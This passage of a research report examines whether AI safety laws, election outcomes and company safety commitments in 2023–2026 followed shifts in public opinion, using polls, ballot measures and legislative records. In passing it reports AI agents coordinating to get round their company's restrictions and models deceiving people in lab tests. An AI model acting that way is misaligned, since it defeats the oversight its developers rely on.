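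Age groups that are more concerned about AI don't always see regulating it as more urgent. In the AP-NORC poll from late September, people under 30 were more concerned about AI than people aged 60 or over. But in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, Balara (2026) reports that 69% of voters under 30 thought it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, compared with 84% of those aged 65 and over. These figures come from a Fox News poll of only 1,002 respondents, so the under-30 group was small, though a 15-point gap is probably too large to be chance. Older Americans also vote at higher rates in midterms, which gives candidates more reason to respond to their sense of urgency.

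### Neither party owns the issue

A voter who cares about AI but thinks both parties would handle it equally badly has no reason to switch parties over the issue. This view of the parties seems to be common. The Associated Press's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that few Americans thought either party had an advantage in handling AI.

The same poll found that 67% of adults disapproved of President Trump's performance on AI. Most of that disapproval probably reflects general dislike of him. The *National Pre-election Study* (2026), a survey of 3,915 likely voters in the last week of October, found that 60% disapproved of the job he was doing as president.

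The Democratic Party could still gain an advantage, since about three-quarters of Democrats told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. But to vote Democratic over AI, Republicans who want strict rules would have to care more about it than about everything else that makes them Republicans.

### When people have to choose

Most surveys let respondents rate every goal as important. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. About half said so about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. These answers show an order of priorities, but respondents didn't have to give up one goal for another.

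Opponents of strict AI rules often argue that regulation would hand China the lead. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety*, reports that when the polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters about this trade-off in April 2026, a majority preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China. More Republicans chose the rules than opposed them, though by a smaller margin than among Democrats or independents. A similar survey in March 2025 found the same preference, even though a majority also wanted to maintain America's lead and slow China's AI development.

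The size of the majority for safety depends on how the choice is set up. When Fox News asked whether regulation should prioritise protecting the public or promoting innovation, 80% chose protection and 19% innovation. In Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country experiment, safety was one of several features of a proposal, and people picked the safety-first proposals only about 56% of the time. The two studies differ in task as well as population. A real bill is closer to the experiment, because it also settles who is in charge and whom the rules bind.

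A pause in AI development divides people more than regulation does. Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) cites a CNBC poll in which 55% of supporters of Trump's MAGA movement wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on regulation, and 27% favoured a pause. Republican politicians depend on these voters in primaries, so supporting a pause would be risky for them even if most Americans favoured one.

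### Do advocacy groups' polls exaggerate?

Advocacy groups don't seem to find much more support for AI regulation than neutral pollsters do. Navigator, a progressive project, found that 66% wanted more regulation. In a Fox News poll, 77% called the issue urgent, and in a Quinnipiac University poll, 86% supported independent safety standards. Navigator's figure is the lowest of the three, although the polls asked different questions.

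Polls on salience agree even more closely. In TrueDot's survey, which an AI company paid for, and in NBC's, 3% of respondents named data centers as the top issue. When asked directly, 57% of TrueDot's respondents said data centers had influenced their votes, compared with 56% in NBC's exit poll. A company trying to reassure politicians can accurately cite the 3%, while a campaigner trying to worry them can accurately cite the 57% from the same survey.

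Sponsors also choose whom to interview. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) reports that an exit poll of battleground voters for the campaign group Climate Power gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centers. AP-NORC surveyed adults in general about AI as a whole and found no clear advantage for either party. Both findings could be right, but a reader who saw only Climate Power's might think that Democrats had a clear advantage on AI overall.

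On local data centers, polls by news organisations and established pollsters disagree with one another by as much as 26 points:

| Poll, 2026 | Where the data center would be | Opposed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NBC News and CBS News exit polls, November | In your community | 76% |
| Gallup, May | In your local area | About 70% |
| CNBC, October | Nearby | 63% |
| Rasmussen Reports, November | Local | 57% |
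| Politico/PF Global, October | Within three miles of home | 50% |

The Gallup figure comes from *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026), which also reports that 48% were strongly opposed. Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* and Politico's *Data center backlash builds as midterms near* (2026) give the two lowest figures. Some of the spread comes from whom the pollsters interviewed, since exit polls include only people who voted, and some probably comes from the answers offered to people with no firm opinion. In the CNBC poll, only 13% supported a nearby data center, so about a quarter took neither side. A headline percentage is hard to interpret without the question and the list of answers, whoever paid for the poll.

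Politico's poll is the most useful of the five for measuring change because it repeated its question. Opposition rose from 28% in January to 50% in October.

### Which worries make people organise

Polls find widespread concern about extinction, jobs and children, but local opposition to data centers has done the most to produce binding decisions.

Worry about extinction has produced open letters and small demonstrations, such as a group the Associated Press photographed holding signs outside New York's City Hall before a council hearing on AI safety. This fits the low priority voters give the subject. In the poll reported by Jain, only about 2% both thought extinction likely and ranked AI among their top two issues.

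Job worries are far more common and have grown. Saad (2026) reports in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* that the share of workers who fear technology will make their job obsolete rose seven points in a year, to 27%. Unionized workers can act on that fear, as Hollywood's writers did when they went on strike in 2023 with limits on AI among their demands. Most American workers have no union, and they can't vote directly on whether their employer may automate their job. Concern about children has led to lawsuits by parents and testimony in Congress. In Toscano and Stone's survey, support for holding companies liable for harm to children helped candidates of both parties.

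Data center developers usually need local permission to build. In February the city council of Wilmington, Ohio, rezoned about 546 acres for data centers. Residents collected enough signatures to put all four rezonings on the November ballot, and about 80% of voters chose to overturn them, although the developer's deal had reportedly already collapsed.

Lundry, who built a tracker of such votes, counted 47 local measures in ten states on 3 November. The side that wanted to restrict data centers won 46 of them, with 73% of roughly 260,000 votes overall. (Tallies from the days just after the vote listed 41 measures, with one or two exceptions.) The result depended on what the measure asked:

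| Type of measure | Number | Average vote for the restrictive side |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advisory vote on whether people want data centers | 10 | 81% |
| Vote on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Ban on data centers of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Moratorium or pause | 7 | 74% |
| Ban above a size or power threshold | 14 | 71% |
| Process rule that doesn't mention data centers | 5 | 51% |

The remaining measure, in Perry, Ohio, set a financial condition on tax breaks and passed with 87%. The restrictive side lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, where about three-quarters of the 430 people who voted rejected a rule requiring a public hearing and an independent review before any large industrial project could be approved. That result should worry supporters of AI safety laws, because those laws consist largely of procedures such as reviews and reports. But five small local votes are weak evidence,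 and none of the measures mentioned AI or data centers.

The country as a whole probably feels less strongly than these landslides suggest, because measures tend to reach the ballot where people have already organised. The landslides are also weak evidence of fear of AI itself. When TrueDot asked people what worried them about data centers, 23% chose higher electricity bills, 15% harms from AI, 15% strain on the grid and 13% water use. Lundry concludes that voters were angry about the cost of living and that data centers were the part of it they could vote against.

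### What the AI industry's money bought

Two rival networks of super PACs (committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates) made AI an issue in congressional races. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025 with around $100 million, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

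The two networks put $50.7 million into the primaries, and Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculates that $21.3 million of it, or 42%, was spent for or against one candidate, Alex Bores. Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act on AI safety, was running for the Democratic nomination in the state's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent heavily to defeat him, and Public First spent even more to support him. He came second to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so the result doesn't show that voters rejected AI regulation or that opposing it wins elections.

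After that, the networks mostly avoided close contests, and Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general-election races. Observers quoted by Sledge think the industry had realised how unpopular it was. White (2026) describes another motive in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*. Such committees give small sums to near-certain winners to buy loyalty and improve their win rate. Either motive would explain why contested races received so little.

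The biggest exception was South Carolina's Senate race. Leading the Future's committees spent $4.1 million to $4.8 million, depending on the count, on the Republican Darline Graham, but she lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline".

White found that the side backed by crypto and AI money lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election. This is a poor measure of AI's unpopularity, because more than $64 million of the $74.7 million the losing side received was crypto money spent on the Ohio Senate race. Committees that favour regulation also backed losing candidates. Public First spent $960,000 in a primary on an Alabama Republican who lost in November, though it also opposed a Colorado Republican who lost. Stan cites a tally by Fortune in which most Republicans backed by either camp lost. The simplest explanation is that it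 was a bad year for Republicans, whichever camp backed them.

### Did AI decide any races?

Inflation and the economy hurt Republicans most, according to CBS News (2026). In NBC's exit poll, 90% of voters called government corruption a crucial or major factor and 89% the cost of living, followed by the war in Iran (74%) and immigration enforcement (73%). AI and data centers were well behind, at 56%.

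Some winners had made data centers central to their campaigns. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown's ads called Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio", and Brown won by about five points. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa beat Governor Greg Abbott after promising to halt new approvals. If 3% of voters chose a candidate on data centers alone, all backed the opponent of data centers, and half would otherwise have voted the other way, the margin would move by three points, less than Brown's lead. But Ohio held 21 of the 47 local votes, so more than 3% of its voters may have put the issue first.

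CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most people who opposed data centers voted for Democrats. But Democrats were already the most likely to be opposed, at 87%. While 62% of Republicans were opposed too, Republicans still voted predominantly for their own party, so for most of them, not wanting a data center nearby was not enough reason to vote for a Democrat.

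Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) argues that data centers mattered in the election. *Reason* agrees, but acknowledges that Democrats who featured data centers in their ads tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. It suggests that candidates of both parties had turned against data centers, leaving little for Democrats to attack. Another possible explanation is that Democrats in difficult races were more likely to try the message. The ads weren't assigned at random, so the comparison can't settle whether they worked.

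If Reason is right about the candidates, local anger changed how politicians behaved before anyone voted. Politico's polling fits this, because supporting data center construction slightly helped a candidate in January but hurt by October. But candidates' promises were mostly about where companies may build and who pays for the electricity. Halting approvals in Texas, as Hinojosa promised, would not require any company to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it.

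## Have AI safety laws followed shifts in opinion?

Several recent laws regulate AI models directly, unlike local votes on data centers. They require companies to assess the dangers of frontier AI (the most capable models of the day) and to report serious accidents. Most of these laws passed with little public attention, which makes them a hard test of whether opinion drives policy.

### How often policy follows opinion

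In 2003 the sociologist Paul Burstein reviewed existing research and found that public opinion affected policy in about three-quarters of the cases measured, and that the effect was large enough to matter in at least a third of them. The effect was stronger on salient issues and remained after accounting for interest groups and parties. According to Faculti's *The Influence of Public Opinion and Advocacy on Public Policy* (2022), Burstein has also suggested that most of what scholars know comes from a small and unrepresentative sample of issues. Pollsters mainly ask about subjects already in the news, where politicians have the most reason to listen, so the three-quarters figure is probably too high for obscure issues.

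Soroka and Wlezien compared polls on public spending with budgets in the United States, Britain and Canada for their 2010 book *Degrees of Democracy*. Governments tended to spend more where the public had been asking for more, especially in prominent policy areas. Soroka and Wlezien also argued that people find it harder to react to policy in federal countries, where several governments share responsibility. Both conditions would tend to weaken the link between opinion and American AI laws, since few voters have heard of these laws and the states and Washington disagree about who should write them.

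In a 2014 paper, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 policy changes that pollsters had asked Americans about between 1981 and 2002. Once they allowed for the preferences of high-income people and organised interest groups, they found that the average citizen's support made almost no difference to whether a change happened. Even changes that 80% of the public favoured became policy only about 43% of the time.

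Critics replied that the study could not clearly separate the influence of middle-income and high-income Americans. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found that the two groups agreed on about 90% of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the high-income side won 53% of the time. With 185 cases, chance alone could produce anything from 43% to 57%, so the rich had no clear advantage. These criticisms do not dispute the influence of interest groups, and on AI the main opponents of strict rules have been companies and their trade associations.

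### Nine measures and the opinion around them

The table's opinion column gives the latest change in a repeated survey from the same country. Pew's figure is the share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI.

| Measure | Proposed | Decided | Latest movement in opinion | Reason its sponsors gave |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | April 2021 | In force 1 August 2024 | No series before 2022, then a jump in worry during the negotiations | Protect safety and rights, and make AI trustworthy |
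| US executive order | No public draft | 30 October 2023 | Pew: 38% to 52% | Manage risks to safety and security while keeping America's lead |
| California SB 1047 | 7 February 2024 | Vetoed 29 September 2024 | Pew: 52% to 51% | Prevent catastrophic harm |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Several bills, merged in 2024 | Passed 26 December 2024 | Excitement: 57% to 75% between 2022 and late 2024 | Promote the industry and build trust |
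| California SB 53 | February 2025 | Signed 29 September 2025 | Pew: 51% to 50% | Carry out an expert report and fill a federal gap |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | Signed December 2025 | Pew: 51% to 50% | Build on California's law while Washington does little |
| Illinois SB 315 | May 2026 | Signed 6 July 2026 | Pew: 50% to 52%. Gallup, "more harm": 31% to 39% | Act before a catastrophe, since Congress won't |
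| Britain's AI bill | Promised July 2024 | Postponed | ONS, "more risks": 25% to 38% | Bind the makers of the most powerful models |
| US bill to ban superintelligence | Announced 3 September 2026 | Not decided | Navigator, AI a top-five issue: 11% to 16% | Companies are losing control of their models |

### Europe's law and Biden's order

Because the EU proposed its law before worry jumped, the rise in worry could only have affected the later stages. The final text contains duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, that the original proposal lacked. But the member states had already written general-purpose AI into the joint position their ministers agreed on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release. The European Parliament added tougher duties in 2023. Public anxiety may have encouraged this, but so may members' own use of ChatGPT.

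In Switzerland, press coverage, public opinion and politicians' attention to AI changed at about the same time. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* found that acceptance of AI fell between 2022 and 2023. It also counted how often members of the Swiss parliament raised AI in formal interventions, and that number rose steeply over roughly the period in which AI's share of Swiss news tripled. This pattern is consistent with the arrival of generative AI affecting all three at once, though yearly counts can't show which changed first.

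If anything, the EU's next step went against public opinion. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk systems, due to take effect in August 2026, by up to 16 months. The technical standards weren't ready, and the Commission wanted to lighten the burden on business. In the Ipsos surveys of the previous two years, nervousness about AI had held roughly steady in Germany and the Netherlands and risen in Hungary.

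Going by dates alone, President Biden's executive order is the best case for opinion coming first. The jump in Pew's polling was complete by early August 2023, and Biden signed the order on 30 October. He was also preparing to run for re-election, which gave him a reason to care what voters thought. But his concern could have had other sources. His officials had spent the same months meeting the heads of AI companies and studying the same new models. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that Biden had found more to worry about after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as its villain.

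Trump revoked the order on the day he took office in January 2025. Pew's figure hardly changed between summer 2024 and summer 2025. The policy changed because an election had changed who was in charge, and voters had hardly considered AI when they chose.

### Why California rejected one bill and passed another

Two California bills on frontier AI come close to a controlled comparison. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first and signed the second exactly a year later. National concern about AI barely changed in between, and Americans became somewhat less negative about it in Gallup's polls.

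Californians had apparently favoured the first bill too. In a July 2024 poll by the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that supported SB 1047, 47% wanted their representatives to vote for it, 15% wanted them to vote against it and 38% weren't sure (AIPI, 2024). Among people with a view, 76% were in favour. Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) gives 80% support nationally and 77% among California voters in an earlier poll. The group co-sponsored the bill and paid for the national survey. The difference between 47% and the other two results may mostly be due to how many undecided people each poll pushed into answering.

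A poll with less potential for bias had a similar result. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it* (2024) reports a September survey of 1,018 likely voters, which the institute designed with an economist who opposed the bill. Supporters outnumbered opponents by 2.5 to one, making up 71% of those with a view.

Meanwhile, opposition in the state Senate grew, even though the bill had been weakened and polls still showed clear support. According to Bustamante's summary for the European Audiovisual Observatory, the Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May, Wiener weakened it on 15 August in response to advice from industry, and the Senate voted 30 to 9 on the amended version at the end of the month. Lobbying is a likelier explanation than a shift in public opinion. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* describes SB 1047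 as the top target of Silicon Valley lobbyists that session, and Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had urged Newsom not to sign.

The bill changed the following year. The details below come from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's official analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), except the row on Anthropic, which comes from KQED.

| | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | SB 53, signed 2025 |
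| --- | --- | --- |
| Main duty | Build in safeguards before training, including a way to shut the model down, and don't release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model |
| Independent audits | Required | Dropped before passage |
| Accident reports | Not the centre of the bill | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
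| Largest fine for a first offence | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training | $1 million |
| Anthropic's position | Cautious support | Endorsed |

SB 1047 would have applied only to models that cost over $100 million to train, so its fine could have exceeded $10 million. SB 53 requires a company to say whether and how it manages catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. It doesn't set a level of safety the company must meet, but the company can be punished for misleading the public or ignoring its own plan.

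Newsom's explanation of the veto accounts for only part of this. Newsom (2024) objected that the bill selected models by size and cost instead of the danger they posed, and that smaller models might be just as dangerous. But SB 53, which he signed, also selects models by size. It covers those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties apply only to companies with over $500 million in yearly revenue. Its one concession to his objection is that a state department must recommend updates to the definitions every year. SB 53 has much the same scope as the vetoed bill but imposes far lighter duties.

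Newsom could also cite an expert report. After the veto, he appointed a working group of academics, which published its recommendations in June 2025. Sen. Scott Wiener's office then reworked the bill to match them more closely, according to Tech Policy Press. In its signing announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), the Office of the Governor of California gave the report and the federal government's failure to act as reasons for the law. Wiener's office argued that the law would make safety practices that companies had already promised mandatory.

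In Kingdon's terms, the specialists' proposal changed while the public mood stayed the same, so the mood can't explain why the outcome changed. The mood could still have mattered. If most Californians had been hostile to regulating AI, Wiener might not have tried a second time, and Newsom might not have invited him to.

### New York and Illinois copy California

The next two state laws drew on earlier ones. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, presented the RAISE Act as building on California's framework. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) describes the Illinois law as modelled on the other two. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws substantially harmonised and a de facto national standard.

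Illinois moved fast once it had a model to copy. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), a senator filed the bill in January 2025 under the title "BUSINESS-TECH", and it then sat idle for over a year. An amendment that Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed on 11 May 2026 seems to have added the AI provisions. The Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 ten days later, and the House passed it 110 to 0 on 27 May. The duties to publish a safety framework and undergo audits don't begin until 2028.

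There is better evidence that this law followed a shift in opinion than that California's did. Americans had become clearly more negative since 2025 on questions about what AI will do to jobs and daily life, although Pew's series was still flat. The three state laws also got stricter over the same period. California's requires no independent audits, New York's requires a single audit and Illinois's requires one every year. That order is consistent with growing public worry, but three laws would fall in order of increasing strictness by chance one time in six.

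The sponsors and the governor cited dangers or a gap in the law, not demand from voters. The House sponsor, Daniel Didech, pointed to a mass shooting inspired by AI, an AI-assisted attack on a water utility and an Anthropic model that the company had called too dangerous as a cyberweapon to release. Governor JB Pritzker blamed Congress for leaving the job to the states. In a statement from the Illinois Senate Democrats, Edly-Allen spoke of acting "before a preventable catastrophe occurs".

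Industry positions had also shifted. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, supported the Illinois bill, including its audits, as did Anthropic. An OpenAI representative told a Senate committee in April that the company still preferred federal rules but saw value in states adopting matching ones. The trade group TechNet objected unsuccessfully to the audits.

Opinion might instead have responded to the laws. If the response were thermostatic, demand for more regulation would have fallen, but Navigator found that it rose between December 2025, the month Hochul signed the RAISE Act, and October 2026, three months after Illinois acted. This is a poor test, though, because Navigator's sample is national and probably few respondents had noticed two state laws.

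### A law without alarm, and alarm without a law

South Korea passed one of the world's first comprehensive AI laws while its people were warming to the technology. The National Assembly voted while the University of Melbourne and KPMG were conducting the second of their two surveys, which found much more excitement about AI than the first. The vote came three weeks after the president declared martial law and twelve days after the Assembly impeached him, so AI can't have been foremost in many voters' minds. Much of the law supports the AI industry, though it also imposes duties for riskier systems. That fits an enthusiastic public, but it might equally reflect a government that wanted an AI industry regardless of public opinion.

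In Britain, by contrast, public worry about AI has risen without producing a safety law. The Labour government said in July 2024 that it would seek legislation on the most powerful models, then repeatedly put it off. Press reports in 2025 attributed the delay to ministers' wish to stay in step with the Trump administration, and later to plans for a broader bill that would also cover copyright. During the delay, the share of adults who saw more risks than benefits in AI rose by 13 percentage points.

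The theory could still hold if British worry has only recently become high enough, or if legislators need more time to react. But a theory that allows any delay fits a law passed at any time, so testing it requires stating the expected delay beforehand.

### The bill to ban superintelligence

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would also pause work on advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules, and would then require approval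 before advanced systems are released. Offenders could face up to 20 years in prison.

Sanders and Casar announced the bill on 3 September, too early for it to be a response to that month's public alarm. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, which began the run of public warnings, came five days later, and Politico's poll on the destruction of humanity came almost two weeks after the announcement. In the latest Navigator poll they could have seen, only 11% of Americans put AI among their top five issues. The summer's break-ins had already happened, however, and the announcement, Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, focuses on them, on a report that more than 1,000 OpenAI agents had coordinated to get round the company's restrictions, and on company promises to stop if models became unsafe. It cites no polls. Sanders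 had also demanded a pause before, so the incidents probably strengthened a position he already held.

By the time Sanders and Casar unveiled their full proposal for a superintelligence ban on 23 September, public attention to the issue had grown. Representative Ro Khanna, who called that day for a safety agreement with China, said that Americans were "deeply concerned about the future of AI", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Sanders said that candidates must start talking about the issue now, according to Wu's *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (2026).

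Other politicians' timing is more suggestive. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that possible presidential candidates for 2028 had rushed out AI proposals in the preceding weeks. Governor Wes Moore of Maryland announced a plan on 22 September. Newsom, who two years earlier had vetoed a bill that required outside audits, signed an order on 18 September to speed up a California law on independent oversight of AI companies. These politicians acted within weeks of a real rise in salience, as we would expect if they were reacting to voters or trying to get ahead of them. But they had seen the same news as voters, including AI executives asking for regulation, and may have been responding to that directly.

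Sanders may also have moved opinion. He has a large following among liberals, the group whose fear of extinction had grown, and his bill gave them a cue from someone they trust while pollsters were conducting their surveys. Either way, the bill is not yet law. The Associated Press said it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, and even the Alliance for Secure AI, which wants Congress to act on superintelligence, praised the sponsors without endorsing the ban.

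### Why a handful of laws can't show a lead or a lag

Suppose the dates of AI laws had nothing to do with public opinion. How often would a law seem to follow a shift anyway? Take the 48 months from December 2022 to December 2026, which contain one jump in Pew's series, and say that a measure "followed" the jump if it came within the next 12 months. Each measure then has a 12/48, or one in four, chance of qualifying by luck. The United States adopted four in that time: Biden's order and the laws of California, New York and Illinois. The probability that at least one of them qualifies is

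1 − (3/4)⁴ ≈ 0.68

Only one, Biden's order, followed a shift in opinion. Even if opinion had no effect, we would expect at least one match about two times in three.

Even if all four measures had come within a year of the jump, that would not rule out luck. New York and Illinois copied California, so the state laws can be counted as one decision, which leaves two decisions in total. The probability that both would fall in the right year by luck is (1/4)², or about 6%, which misses the usual 5% standard for statistical significance. If all four measures were separate decisions, the probability would be 1 in 256.

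The answer also depends on which opinion series we choose and how we date a law. In Jason Jones's daily survey, American support for AI development turned at about 18 April 2025. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act appear to follow that turn if we date them by when they became law, five to eight months after it, but to lead it if we date them by when legislators introduced them, a month or two before it. The Illinois bill came three months before the turn if we count from the filing of "BUSINESS-TECH", or 13 months after if we count from the AI amendment.

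These comparisons all set state laws beside national polls, because nobody has tracked opinion on AI among voters in California, New York or Illinois over the years in question. The people who wrote the 2025 laws also couldn't have known about Jones's turning point, which became apparent only later.

### Where better evidence could come from

Legislative records are better evidence than timing of what drove these decisions. The official analysis of SB 53 lists its sponsors (Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action), its opponents, and a dozen ways in which Wiener narrowed it to answer objections. It bases the case for the bill on the working group's report, laboratory tests in which models deceived people, and warnings from experts. Neither Newsom's veto message nor his signing announcement mentions a poll. This is only weak evidence against the idea that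 opinion drove these decisions, because politicians prefer to say they acted on the merits.

The SB 1047 campaign also provided a small natural test of whether polls persuade legislators. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI) surveyed 1,000 California voters on 4 and 5 August 2024. In *Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047, Disagree With Anthropic’s Proposed Changes*, AIPI's director claimed an "undeniable public mandate" for the bill as it stood. Ten days after the interviews, Wiener weakened the bill, including by dropping the new state division that the poll's respondents had wanted to keep. Bold Decision (2024) interviewed 1,005 likely voters from 9 to 12 August and found that 51% thought AI policy was best made at the federal level, while 25% preferred the state level. Legislators could therefore cite a poll to justify either vote.

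Commissioned polls at least show that campaigners think legislators care about public opinion, since they wouldn't pay for them otherwise. After the veto, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a co-sponsor of the bill, still appealed to public opinion, saying in a statement released by Sen. Scott Wiener's office that people wanted their leaders to act.

Votes by individual legislators would be more useful if they differed more. In California's Assembly, 48 of the 80 members voted for SB 1047, 16 voted against it and 16 didn't vote. Researchers could check whether the members who didn't vote for it came from districts with less worry about AI or more technology companies, or had received more of the industry's money. They would need opinion estimates for each district, which they could build from a large statewide survey. The Illinois House vote can't be used this way because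 it was unanimous, 110 to 0.

Interviews, calendars and private memos could show whether a governor's staff looked at polls before a decision. Historians studying older policies have found such material in government archives, usually decades later.

The most convincing way to test whether legislators follow public opinion is to run an experiment on them. In 2008 Daniel Butler and David Nickerson polled voters in New Mexico about a spending proposal and sent the district results to a randomly chosen half of the state's House members. Those who received the results were more likely to vote as their constituents wanted. This suggests that legislators often don't know what their voters think and will act on that information when they get it, at least on a budget question that most people understand. The groups that already pay for polls on AI bills could repeat the experiment by giving their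 district results to a randomly chosen half of a legislature before the next vote.

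## Have AI companies' safety commitments followed shifts in opinion?

A chief executive can make a voluntary commitment (a public promise that no law obliges a company to make or keep) without the legislative majority that an AI law needs. If public worry drives both, voluntary commitments should react to it faster than laws do. The table lists the main commitments, each with the latest change in American opinion before it.

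| Commitment | Date | Latest movement in opinion | What else explains the timing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White House commitments | 21 July 2023 | Pew, more concerned than excited: 38% to 52% (second survey began ten days later) | GPT-4, talks with the White House since May |
| First company frameworks | September–December 2023 | YouGov, extinction: 46% to 43% | British summit in November |
| Seoul commitments | 21 May 2024 | YouGov, extinction: 43% to 39% | Summit date |
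| OpenAI loosens its framework | April 2025 | YouGov, extinction: 36% to 37% | Competition |
| Anthropic loosens its policy | February 2026 | YouGov, negative effects on society: 34% to 47% | Competition |
| Government testing before release | May–June 2026 | Quinnipiac, more harm in daily life: 44% to 55% | Anthropic's Mythos model |
| Pacing commitments | 12 September 2026 | Navigator, AI a top-five issue: 7% to 11% | Break-ins, staff pressure, a resignation |
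| White House Accord | 29 September 2026 | Navigator, AI a top-five issue: 11% to 16% | Break-ins, midterm elections |

### The first promises

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight promises to the Biden administration. These included testing models before release, partly with outside experts, and protecting model weights (the files that make up a trained model) from theft. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, joined that September, according to a White House announcement that Longterm Wiki reproduces.

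Americans had become more worried about AI at some point in the months before the companies made their promises. But the White House had also called in the heads of four of the companies in May. It presented the promises as a first step while it prepared an executive order and sought legislation, so the companies signed knowing that binding rules might follow.

Anthropic published the first safety framework, a company's plan for handling its models as they become more dangerous, on 19 September 2023. It required stricter safeguards at each level of ability, and Anthropic promised to pause training if the safeguards weren't ready. OpenAI published its own draft in December. Concern about extinction had slipped since April, so rising worry didn't prompt either framework. The British government had asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies before its summit in November, and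 by December OpenAI also had a competitor's example to match.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The frameworks would state what level of risk the companies considered intolerable, and the companies would not develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. This was stricter than anything in the White House commitments, even though concern about extinction had fallen further. The date of the summit set the timing. The companies also knew that rules were on the way, because EU ministers gave the AI Act final approval and California's Senate passed SB 1047 on the day of the Seoul announcement.

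### Promises that companies loosened

OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025 and reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones. That month, Americans' concern about extinction from AI was near its low, and support for AI development in Jason Jones's daily survey was at its peak. But the share expecting AI to harm society had risen over the winter.

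Anthropic loosened its safety policy in February 2026, after opinion had clearly turned more negative. Version 3.0 dropped the promise to pause unilaterally. Jared Kaplan, now the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that such a promise made little sense while competitors raced ahead. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company now publishes a report assessing the risks and giving its reasons for going ahead. It can therefore say that risk across the industry is unacceptably high and still proceed, which is hard to reconcile with what it promised in Seoul. The board and a separate trust must approve the report if Anthropic's case for going ahead rests partly on how little risk its model would add. An outside reviewer has to check the report only if the model is exceptionally capable and Anthropic has redacted much of the report.

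Anthropic loosened its safety policy in early 2026, the opposite of what we would expect if companies' promises followed public worry. The weaker threat of federal rules fits the change better. Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025 and moved against state AI laws that December. California's SB 53 may also have unintentionally encouraged the loosening. Since January 2026 the state has been able to penalize a company for ignoring its own published safety plan, which gives companies a reason to remove promises they might break. Nobody has shown that this influenced Anthropic, which supported the law.

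### Testing before release

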